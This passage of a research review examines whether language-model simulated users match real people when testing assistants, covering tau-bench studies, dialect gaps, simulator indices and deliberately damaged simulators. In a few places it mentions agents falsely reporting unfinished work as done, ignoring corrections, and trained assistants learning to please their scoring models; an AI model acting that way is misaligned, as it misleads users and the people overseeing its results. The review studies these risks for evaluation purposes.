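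To compare simulated users with people, the researchers first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks by how many times the agent succeeded, from zero to five, and chose three tasks from each of the six groups. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is 50 percent by construction. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in four tasks each, which took about 35 to 40 minutes.

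With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. That is close to 50 percent, but an average can hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used an expected calibration error, which compares the two kinds of user at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with human users at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The error is zero only if the two rates match at every level. For the American users, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The gaps were largest on tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs and on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. With people, it completed the first group 30.8 percent of the time and the second only 39.0 percent of the time.

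The results also differed between groups of participants. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Participants | Age | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| | 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
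| | 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| | all | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| | all | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among the oldest participants, although only 22 AAVE speakers were over 55, compared with about 40 people in each of the other groups. Because dialect and race coincide in this sample, the study can't show whether dialect, race or something else associated with them caused the difference. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

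A tester relying on the simulated customers would thus have been about right on average for one group of Americans and about ten points too optimistic for the other. This may be because language models are better at imitating people who already write like the model. *Real or Robotic?* (2026) found this pattern by comparing 100,000 simulated conversations with real ones from WildChat.

### Why two studies of the same benchmark seem to disagree

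Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to take part in τ-bench as users. Three people attempted each of the benchmark's 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers also ran 31 user simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8 percent of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to simulate users or sound human. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

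This study finds that simulators mostly make an agent look better than it is, while the earlier study by Seshadri and colleagues finds errors in both directions. The two findings are closer than they sound, because the simulated customers in the earlier study also made the agent look better on average, by 4.8 points for the American sample.

If the six difficulty levels count equally, nearly all of the underestimation comes from the three tasks at the hardest level. The overestimates and underestimates add up to 15.1 points and differ by 4.8, so the underestimates contribute about 5.1. The hardest level alone contributes 30.8 ÷ 6, which is also about 5.1. The researchers had picked those three tasks because the agent failed every simulated run, so any error had to be an underestimate.

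Chance probably explains part of that gap. An agent that completes a task 30 percent of the time with simulated customers will still fail five attempts in a row about one time in six (0.7⁵ = 0.17). If a researcher selects tasks because the agent failed all five attempts, the agent will tend to do better when it tries them again, whether the customer is human or simulated. It will tend to do worse on tasks selected for five successes. Measuring how much of the gap is due to chance would require running the same simulator on the same 18 tasks again. Seshadri and colleagues report a rerun, but they instructed the simulated customer to be less polite. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which could be due to the new instruction, chance or both.

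Zhou, Sun and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they used every task and averaged each task's difficulty over all 31 simulators. They also compared groups of people with one another and found a calibration error of 8.1 points. Some of the 15.1 points in the earlier study would therefore probably have appeared even if a second group of people had replaced the simulator.

A more serious problem in both studies is that participants can misread their instruction sheets, which real customers don't have. Misreadings lower the success rate with people, so simulators seem to inflate the agent's success rate more than they do. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and found that the user alone caused the failure in 62 percent of the human conversations and 40 percent of the simulated ones. Some of these user mistakes are the kind real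 customers make, such as forgetting to mention part of a request.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this effect by using a language model to screen out conversations in which the participant had not played the role properly. The agent still did better with most simulators than with people, which makes their finding of inflation the more trustworthy one. The exact size of the inflation is less certain, because the screening may also have removed people who were no more careless than ordinary customers.

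### How simulated customers behave

An agent may do better with simulated customers because they are easier to deal with. In a task that Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe, a real person took eight turns to return an air purifier, giving a name and postcode when asked. GPT-4o played the same customer in full, courteous sentences and finished in three turns.

In their data, people wrote messages of three words or fewer in 29 percent of their turns, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns, and people were polite in 15 percent of theirs. UserLM-8B, the simulator trained on real users' messages, included 4.8 details such as order numbers and email addresses in each message, while people included 2.6. Seshadri and colleagues likewise found polite phrases in 39 percent of simulated turns and 20 percent of human ones, although the conversations were about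 equally long.

Detecting stubbornness depends more on what users do after a mistake. In one airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human participant answered bluntly and twice repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologised, admitted it wasn't sure which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found. That customer gives the agent no clear correction to ignore, so a test would be unlikely to reveal stubbornness. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a pattern, so it doesn't show how often simulated customers give way like this.

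To compare simulators overall, Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + error reaction + outcomes + ratings) ÷ 6

The first four scores describe behaviour. Style covers such things as length and politeness, and information covers how many details the user gives and how early. Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty, and error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. Each score is an average over several measures, and for each measure the researchers compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

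similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o's rate of politeness is 49.0 percent and people's is 15.3 percent, which gives a similarity score of 48. For very short messages, the rates are 1.0 percent for GPT-4o and 29.0 percent for people, which gives a score of 7. The outcome score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The ratings score measures how closely the model's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers.

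| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
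| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the 31 simulators. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 59.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's outcomes as closely as one group of people matched another, but it behaved very differently from them. A tester who compared only agents' success rates with people and with simulators would have approved it.

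The index weights all six parts equally, which suits some purposes better than others. DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 16.7 points below people, and 7 of those points come from style. An assistant probably behaves much the same whether or not the customer says "please". Only 1 point comes from error reaction, the part most relevant to stubbornness. That small gap offers limited reassurance because the error reaction score is a weak measure of how people respond to mistakes.

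The researchers counted reactions by searching all the user's messages for certain words, without checking whether the agent had just made an error. For example, "instead" counts as a sign that the user is changing approach. One participant opened a conversation by asking to exchange a luggage set for the same one "just in red instead", which would count even though the agent had done nothing yet. "Wrong reservation", on the other hand, is a plain correction but contains none of the phrases the researchers give as examples of pushback, such as "are you sure?". Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects how common such language is, not how users respond to a particular failure.

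The behavioural part of the index also misses some serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, such as by telling it to approve broken work or giving it a different goal, and the behavioural score did not reliably drop for any of them. People built apps, documents and similar things in these sessions, so the behavioural part may do better on the customer-service tasks it was made for.

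Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to correct the differences by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, its share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 percent, compared with 11 percent for people, and it gave slightly less information at the start. But it expressed uncertainty in 13 percent of turns, about twice as often as people, and sounded no more frustrated than before. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

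When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, it matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian and Kenyan participants more closely, but speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians less closely. Giving it a typical name and home city from each country made it a better match for Indians, a worse one for Kenyans and about the same for Nigerians. Prompts can change how the simulated user behaves, but so far nobody can predict from the wording whether the change will make it more like real people.

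### Ratings and automatic scores

After each conversation, Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked participants to rate the agent, and had language models answer the same survey. They examined GPT-5.1's answers in detail because its agreement with people was about average. When rating whether the agent seemed human ("no", "partially" or "yes"), GPT-5.1 scored it more than one step higher than people did, on average. Its ratings were 0.83 steps higher on a five-step question about using the agent again, and its overall scores were higher by 18 percent of the scale. It gave slightly lower ratings than people only on whether the agent had completed the task.

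GPT-5.1 might still rank agents correctly, but the study can't show this because people tried only one agent. The results do show that GPT-5.1's ratings can't be used directly as a measure of how satisfied customers would be.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 percent of those marked as successes. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers, and satisfaction was again almost unrelated to task success (correlation −0.147).

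Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the automatic check is too narrow, and they are surely right in part. There may be more than one acceptable way to resolve a request, and other researchers have found errors in the benchmark's tasks. But the participants' view isn't a safe standard either. They had no list of the correct database changes, so they had little reason to doubt an agent that said it had processed a return. Some of the 70.6 percent may therefore be false reports that people believed. The study doesn't separate these from cases where the check was too strict, which anyone measuring overclaiming would need to do.

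### Agreement about which assistant is better

Both τ-bench studies had people talk to a single agent, so neither can show whether simulated users rank assistants as people do. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. Its 909 conversations were between 107 online workers and nine assistants, all from 2024. The workers chose either a maths problem to solve with the assistant's help or a document to write. The conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average, and afterwards the workers rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user with the same assistant and the same problem or topic, and an LLM judge, also GPT-4o, rated the new conversation.

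With ordinary instructions, the simulated user wrote about 90 words per message in the maths task, while people wrote 16. Dou and colleagues therefore added a user profile, which a language model extracted from the real conversation. A full profile describes what the person knew or wanted and how they wrote and responded, such as whether they gave short answers or asked for clarification. Describing only the interaction style worked best in the maths task, but the full profile worked best in the writing task.

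The table shows rank correlations between the ratings from simulated conversations and people's ratings. A value of 1 means both put the items in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For the middle row, the researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each pairing of an assistant with one of three levels of maths difficulty or one of three types of document.

| What the ratings compare | Maths, no profile | Maths, best profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, best profile |
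|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Profiles clearly help at the group level, which Dou and colleagues emphasise. For single conversations, agreement is low with or without profiles. People don't agree much with each other at this level either. When two workers used the same assistant for the same writing topic, their ratings differed by more than a point 42 percent of the time.

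The last row matters most to a tester choosing between assistants. In the maths task, the simulated user ranked the nine assistants in almost the same order as people did, even without a profile. In the writing task, the order was quite different, but people had given seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, too close to rank them meaningfully. People rated the two weakest assistants clearly lower, and the simulated ratings followed the human ones closely when compared by size instead of rank (a correlation of 0.93). This suggests that simulated users can identify an assistant that is clearly worse, but they have not been shown to distinguish between good ones.

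Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge rather than the simulated user. GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for writing across the 27 groups. Replacing the person with a simulated user lowered these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The drop was larger for writing, where the user contributes more of the content.

The benefit of profiles is probably somewhat overstated, because each profile comes from the same conversation that the simulator must reproduce. If a bad tutor made a worker irritable, the profile may describe an irritable person, and the simulator will then be irritable with the same tutor. The simulator's and worker's ratings would agree partly because the profile had preserved the worker's opinion. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues count this as a recognised fault, one of the ten they list.

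Dou and colleagues later used one fixed set of profiles to test 18 assistants, so every assistant had the same simulated users. But they didn't have people rate the newer assistants, so nobody knows whether the agreement holds for those assistants.

Making the simulated messages more lifelike also did not always make the ratings more accurate. The messages were most similar to people's when the researchers added a length limit to the profile, but in both tasks the ratings agreed better with people's ratings without it.

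### Whether a simulated user loses patience

A simulator that fits people's behaviour with one assistant may not fit it with another, and testers usually want to try new assistants. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConvApparel*, using online clothes shopping. They paid 897 people to look for items such as shoes and coats, and collected 4,146 conversations. About one in five were with a deliberately bad agent, which subtly misinterpreted keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched the catalogue poorly. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn. The average frustration score was 0.06 with the good agent and 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

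The researchers then had two simulators that had learned only from conversations with the good agent talk to the bad one. One was a model fine-tuned on those conversations. The other looked up the three most similar real conversations before each message and used them as examples. Both changed in the same direction as people, showing more frustration, asking more clarifying questions and accepting fewer recommendations. A third simulator, which was only prompted, adapted much less, although it was instructed to leave if it became too annoyed. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in an article also called *ConvApparel*, describe the prompted simulator as unnaturally polite and patient.

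This result counts against the most common kind of simulated user, because if it stays content whatever the assistant does, its satisfaction score will hardly fall when the assistant fails. The result is more favourable to trained simulators, since it suggests they learn something about how people react and don't just repeat the mood of the conversations they were trained on.

However, the LLM judge that measured the simulators' frustration was not good at recognising what people felt. In real conversations, its ratings correlated at only about 0.17 with the participants' own ratings of both satisfaction and frustration. Human observers who read the same conversations did no better (0.16 and 0.12), but their ratings agreed fairly well with the judge's (0.58 and 0.49). The experiment therefore shows that the trained simulators write like people who seem frustrated to a reader. It is uncertain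 whether they would give up or complain at the same point as someone who is actually frustrated.

The bad agent was also unhelpful in only one way, and it was obvious because a shopper could see that the shoes were wrong. Nobody has tried the same experiment with an assistant that keeps defending a mistaken diagnosis or politely reports work it hasn't done. A simulator could pass the shopping test and still accept the false report that the Berlin manager's dates were fixed.

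Meshi and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell simulated conversations from real ones. It was right 99 percent of the time and on average gave the simulated conversations a 0.4 percent probability of being human. The people who judged coding sessions for Wu and colleagues could not reliably tell the difference, but a classifier can use patterns that people overlook. A much simpler program that used only single words and word pairs was right 92 percent of the time. Many of these differences in wording may not affect an assistant, so being easy to detect does not by itself disqualify a simulator.

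### Paid participants, short sessions and older agents

In all four studies, the people were paid and had nothing of their own at stake. The shoppers were told to act as if they meant to buy, and the people playing τ-bench customers returned goods they had never owned. Someone who really needs a refund may push harder, check the result more carefully or give up and call the shop. The maths and writing tasks were closer to ordinary use because workers could choose a problem or topic that interested them.

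Evidence from real customers suggests that the gap is not just a product of role-play. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) used records of 31,865 real online shopping sessions to test how well language models reproduce customers' actions. Prompted models got 11.9 percent of the actions right, and a model fine-tuned on such records got 17.3 percent. The test is very demanding, since a simulated shopper could click on something different and still behave plausibly. It also covers actions on a website rather than conversations with an assistant.

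The conversations in these studies were also short. Shopping conversations averaged fewer than four turns, maths and writing conversations seven or eight, and Seshadri and colleagues' retail conversations about 15. Small differences in patience between simulated and real users have more time to add up in a coding session with dozens of user messages. For example, a person may stop explaining a mistake after correcting it four times, and these studies offered few chances to observe that.

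People in these studies talked to agents from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may fail in ways that provoke different reactions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of the five simulators they tried stayed nearly the same. However, they compared these simulators with people who had talked to GPT-5.2. To learn whether a simulator is still realistic with a new agent, researchers would need to have people talk to that agent too.

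## How to tell whether a simulator is good enough

A simulated user can be good in three ways. It can resemble real users, rank assistants in the order that real users would, or help train assistants that serve real users better. A simulator can meet one of these standards and fail the others, so evidence that it meets one does not show that it meets all three.

The distinction is older than language models. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young complained that the field had no established criteria for evaluating simulated users. In *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, Pietquin and Hastie (2013) then set out eight properties of an ideal measure for simulators. Three match the standards above. The measure should show how closely simulated dialogues resemble recorded ones, how well the simulator predicts a system's performance with real users, and how good a strategy a system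 learns by training against the simulator. Predicting performance is harder than ranking systems because the scores must be right as well as their order.

Suppose a simulated manager writes short, impatient messages like the real manager in Berlin but approves whatever the assistant delivers. Her approval can't distinguish a good assistant from a bad one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found a case like this among ordinary simulated sessions. The simulated user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the image files, while another produced only text to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

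A simulator can also rank assistants as people do without resembling them. In SimulatorArena, the simulated user with ordinary instructions wrote far longer messages than people did, but its ranking of the nine maths assistants almost exactly matched theirs.

An assistant can adapt to a simulator's quirks during training but not once it is finished, so a simulator that ranks finished assistants correctly may still teach bad habits when used for training. An unrealistic simulator may also teach good habits. For example, a simulated manager who withholds the time zone in every session might teach an assistant to ask for it. Real managers would not withhold it every time, so these sessions would be a poor guide to how often the assistant succeeds with them.

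### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for creating simulated users and reports another blind test of how closely they resemble real ones. The system starts from a real request, has a language model infer what sort of person might have sent it, and gives the simulated user a set of related memories to reveal gradually. Annotators read 64 transcripts, with about six user turns each. Sixteen were real, 16 came from the full system and 32 came from two weaker versions of it. They judged 75 percent of the real sessions and 72 percent of the full system's sessions to be human, compared with 66 and 62 percent for the weaker versions. Their overall accuracy was 51.6 percent, about what guessing would give.

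This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with two judgements per transcript, which would mean the annotators got 33 of 64 judgements right when comparing real sessions with the full system's. With so few judgements, their true accuracy could plausibly be between about 39 and 64 percent. The gap between 75 and 72 percent would be a single judgement. The annotators also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Perhaps the simulated sessions had no telltale signs, or perhaps the annotators were bad at the task, in which case a much worse simulator might also have passed.

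Readers can also find a conversation believable without knowing whether a real user would have reacted the same way. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) tested reactions more directly in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* by checking whether simulators criticise the assistant at the same points as real users.

Naous and colleagues began with conversations from WildChat. For each user reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an assessment of the assistant's last message from the user's point of view, including a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a label for the reaction (critique, praise or neutral). They then trained Gemma 3 models to write such an assessment before each user message. They call this feedback latent because the assistant never sees it. The idea is that users may notice a fault but not mention it, for example when they just rephrase the request.

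For the test, each simulator received a real conversation up to a certain turn and wrote the next user message. Gemini then labelled that message as a critique or not. The score combines precision, the share of the simulator's critiques that came where the real user criticised, with recall, the share of real critiques that the simulator matched:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

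The table gives this score out of 100. The last column shows how closely the simulated messages match real ones on ten statistical properties, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Simulator | Timing of criticism (F1) | Match to users' language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 79.0 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 67.1 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained on messages | 74.4 | 0.77 |
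| Gemma 3 12B, trained with latent feedback | 73.0 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 72.4 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained on messages | 73.8 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained with latent feedback | 69.9 | 0.85 |

Writing like a user and criticising when a user would are evidently different abilities. Gemini wrote much less like real users than the trained simulators did, but it matched the timing of their criticism best. Gemini may have had an advantage because it also labelled the reactions. Latent feedback didn't improve the timing over ordinary training on messages, and Naous and colleagues found that it made the simulators more reluctant to criticise. Its main benefit is that the simulator also produces ratings. On the human-rated conversations from SimulatorArena, the 12B simulator's ratings correlated with people's at 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the prompted version.

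The timing scores are also less impressive than they look. Naous and colleagues deliberately included many conversations with complaints, so real users criticised the assistant in 37 percent of the test turns. A simulator that criticised at every turn would score about 54. In the full data, users criticised in only 14 percent of turns, so a larger share of the simulator's criticisms would be false alarms and the scores would probably be lower. The test also covers only one reply at a time, so it can show whether the simulated manager objects to the first edit of the template, but not what she does after the assistant ignores her objection.

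Researchers also need to decide whether a simulator should match users in general or one particular user, which is harder. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder task. A language model read a conversation and described the user's task and behaviour, a simulator used the description to play that user with a new assistant, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how well the simulated user reproduced the original user's behaviour. Simulations based on GPT-5.5's descriptions averaged only 3.9, compared with 4.95 for those based on descriptions from a much smaller model trained for the job. The smaller model did better partly because it replaced vague labels like "goal-oriented" with behaviour that a simulator could copy, such as adding constraints one at a time.

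When Mehri and colleagues simulated a user from a description of that user's behaviour in a different conversation, the simulation was only modestly better than with a description of another user. Testers therefore can't assume that a description based on one old conversation is enough to predict how one kind of customer would treat a new assistant.

### Whether simulated users help in training

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that the best measure of a simulator is how well people get on with an assistant trained against it. They trained copies of the same small assistant with reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a prompted model, and another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat. The reward was the score that two LLM judges gave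 the assistant after each conversation.

In the user study, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from it. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95 percent interval 46.5 to 54.9), so people showed no clear preference. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 percent with the one trained with the prompted simulator (53.4 to 61.1).

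The two simulators gave different results when Suh and colleagues used them to test the same assistants. The judges' scores are out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

With the prompted simulator as the user, both kinds of training seem to improve the assistant by 20 points, but people saw an improvement from only one of them. A developer who tested with the same simulator used in training would have seen a gain that the people in the study didn't notice.

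The fine-tuned simulator does better, since it separates the two trained assistants. But it also puts the assistant trained with the prompted simulator 12 points above the untrained one, although people had no clear preference between them. A likely reason is that the models that scored these tests had also supplied the rewards in training, so the assistants may have learned to give responses that those models score highly, no matter who played the user. The tasks also differed, since the simulated conversations covered many topics while people only did writing tasks.

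Using a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a significantly better assistant, at least on WildBench, but using a larger prompted simulator did not. WildBench is a static benchmark in which a judge checks an assistant's reply to a real conversation against a list of requirements. There, the choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for maths or coding.

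These results show that a more realistic simulator can produce an assistant that people prefer, but not how large the benefit would be for the assistants people use today. Suh and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and used only the larger one in the user study. They also capped training conversations at five exchanges. Naous and colleagues, who also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, found a much smaller advantage. Assistants trained with prompted simulators satisfied about 40 percent of the WildBench requirements, compared with about 41 percent for those trained with fine-tuned or latent-feedback simulators. This may be because their simulated conversations all began with a real user's message, which gave the prompted simulator a more realistic start.

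Real users' words alone may not be enough for training either. Lv and colleagues trained one agent on recorded sessions with real users and another on sessions with their simulated users. On their benchmark, the agent trained on real sessions scored 75.6 percent, the one trained on simulated sessions scored 80.3, and the untrained agent scored 76.2. They suggest that recorded users can't adapt to what the agent does. But the benchmark's users were also simulated, in much the same style as the simulated users in the training data, which could have favoured the agent trained on them.

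None of these training studies counted stubborn sessions, missed questions or false reports. In the user study, people chose between two replies before seeing where the conversation would lead, so a reply that confidently claimed success could win even if the claim was false.

### Damaging simulators to test the checks

Researchers now often assess simulators with evaluation suites, sets of scores for realism, consistency and agreement with people. A high score is useful only if a bad simulator would have scored lower. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether it would by damaging a simulator on purpose.

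A language model extracted a profile of the user's goal, requirements and manner from each real session the researchers had collected, and a simulator used the profile to repeat the session with a new agent. The researchers ran each session once with the normal simulator, as a control, and again after making one of ten changes.

| Damage | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Agent favouritism | Excuses errors by one chosen agent and praises it more warmly |
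| Inherited dissatisfaction | Distrusts every agent because the real user disliked the original one |
| Approving broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing requirements |
| Premature stop | Leaves after about half as many turns as the real user |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages |
| Changed goal | Asks for a different product, such as a case report instead of a court petition |
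| Lost requirements | Forgets any firm requirement that was not in the opening message |
| Changed manner | Writes in a different style, such as bureaucratic prose |
| Joint debugging | Diagnoses faults and proposes technical fixes |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening message |

The paired design matters because some sessions are much harder than others. Both runs use the same opening message, files and agent, so the researchers can subtract one score from the other:

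drop = score of the control run − score of the damaged run

They average the drop over all pairs and calculate a 95 percent interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the score has detected the damage. An average drop of 6 points would count with an interval from 2 to 10, but not with one from −1 to 13. For scores that describe a whole population, they repeatedly draw 100 sessions, compare the control and damaged versions of each set, and apply a similar rule. A suite counts as detecting a type of damage if any of its scores detects it.

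By this rule, the suites adapted from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten types of damage. The suite from VISTA, a toolkit for building simulated users, caught five. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index caught none. All four missed favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranking, which a tester needs to get right.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own suite, which caught all ten. It measures agreement with a reference ranking of agents, resemblance to users as a population, and faithfulness to each individual user. They applied it to six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulators in the first three rows of the table are prompted with their user profiles and differ only in the underlying model. The overall score is the geometric mean of the other three.

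| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| Profile, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| SimulatorArena's, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| τ²-bench's, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led in all three columns. SimulatorArena's was the best at ranking agents. It put 30 of the 36 possible pairs in the reference order, compared with 26 for the profile-based simulator with Sonnet 5. But three other simulators resembled individual users more closely. MIMESIS-9B, the only trained simulator, was the worst at ranking. Its training may not be the reason, because it had only the agent's messages, while the profile-based simulators could also inspect the files. Still, a tester can't assume that a trained simulator will rank agents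 better just because one proved more useful in training.

The ranking score also has a flaw in how it treats the end of a session. An LLM judge labels the user's reactions, and each agent's score rises whenever the user accepts something or ends the session, and falls whenever she corrects or rejects something. The score therefore improves when a user gives up, or when she leaves because she believes a false report. The reference ranking uses the same judge's labels of real sessions and counts endings the same way, so agreement between the two rankings can't reveal this error.

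### How much catching ten out of ten proves

The new suite's perfect result is weaker evidence than the failures of the older suites, because Zhou, Hsu and colleagues chose the types of damage, saw which ones existing suites missed and designed their own suite in response. Some of its scores match the damage almost one to one. For example, one score checks whether the user kept the original requirements, and one type of damage removes them. The suite's success on these ten faults doesn't show that it would catch others.

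The detection rule also favours suites with many scores. A score that a change doesn't affect still has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to drop reliably. With eight independent scores, at least one would give a false alarm about 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.975⁸), though the figure would differ in a real suite because its scores overlap. All ten changes were meant to be harmful, so the number a suite detects doesn't show how often it would also flag a harmless one.

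A detection can also be slight. Favouritism lowered the new suite's agreement with the reference ranking by 0.04, which counted as a detection, and SimulatorArena's by 0.03, which didn't because the interval included zero. The new suite detected premature stopping through its requirements score, but the control run scored higher than the damaged run in only 56 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. Its population scores missed the problem because the undamaged simulator talked for longer than real users did, so cutting its sessions short made their length more realistic.

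Real simulators are more likely to have a fault in some sessions than in all of them, and these partial faults are even harder to detect. The new suite's best population score always separated damaged groups from undamaged ones when every simulated user approved broken work, but none of its population scores did better than chance when only half of them did.

A missed fault, however, is informative no matter who chose the fault. VISTA's best score rated groups that approved broken work above undamaged groups about 99 percent of the time, so it is unsuitable for deciding whether a simulator can judge finished work. VISTA may still be useful for its original purpose, because Zhou, Hsu and colleagues adapted the older suites, not all of which were built for this kind of session.

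Whether a simulator has gone wrong is also sometimes debatable. In one session, a real user asked the agent for YouTube channel ideas and picked alternate history from its suggestions. The simulated user, talking to a different agent, chose internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks for keeping to the goal, but the new suite reported a major departure from it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues treat the full marks as a mistake by the older suites. But a different agent's suggestions could reasonably have led the same real user to another topic.

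The method is more useful to a tester than the count of ten. A tester measuring stubbornness could damage a simulator so that it objects once and then drops the matter, and check whether the suite's scores change. To test for overclaiming, the tester could make the simulated user believe every report of success. If the scores stay the same, they are no evidence that the undamaged simulator is free of that fault.

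## What user satisfaction measures

Language models that play users tend to rate assistants higher than people do. Even if a simulated user predicted a person's rating perfectly, that rating would only measure how satisfied the person was, and most testers want to know whether the assistant helped. Researchers have studied the connection between satisfaction and helpfulness since the 1990s, when they began asking why callers liked some telephone systems better than others.

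### Success, effort and a fitted score

An influential early answer came from Walker, Litman and colleagues in *PARADISE* (1997). They assumed that users are satisfied when a conversation achieves its purpose and costs them little effort, and combined the two in one formula:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) is task success, and each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The weights α and wᵢ set how much each part counts. The function N puts the measures on the same scale by subtracting from each its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average.

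To measure success, the tester compares the information exchanged with a key. For a train enquiry, the key lists the two cities, the time of day and the departure time of the right train. Some values would match by chance, so κ corrects for this:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

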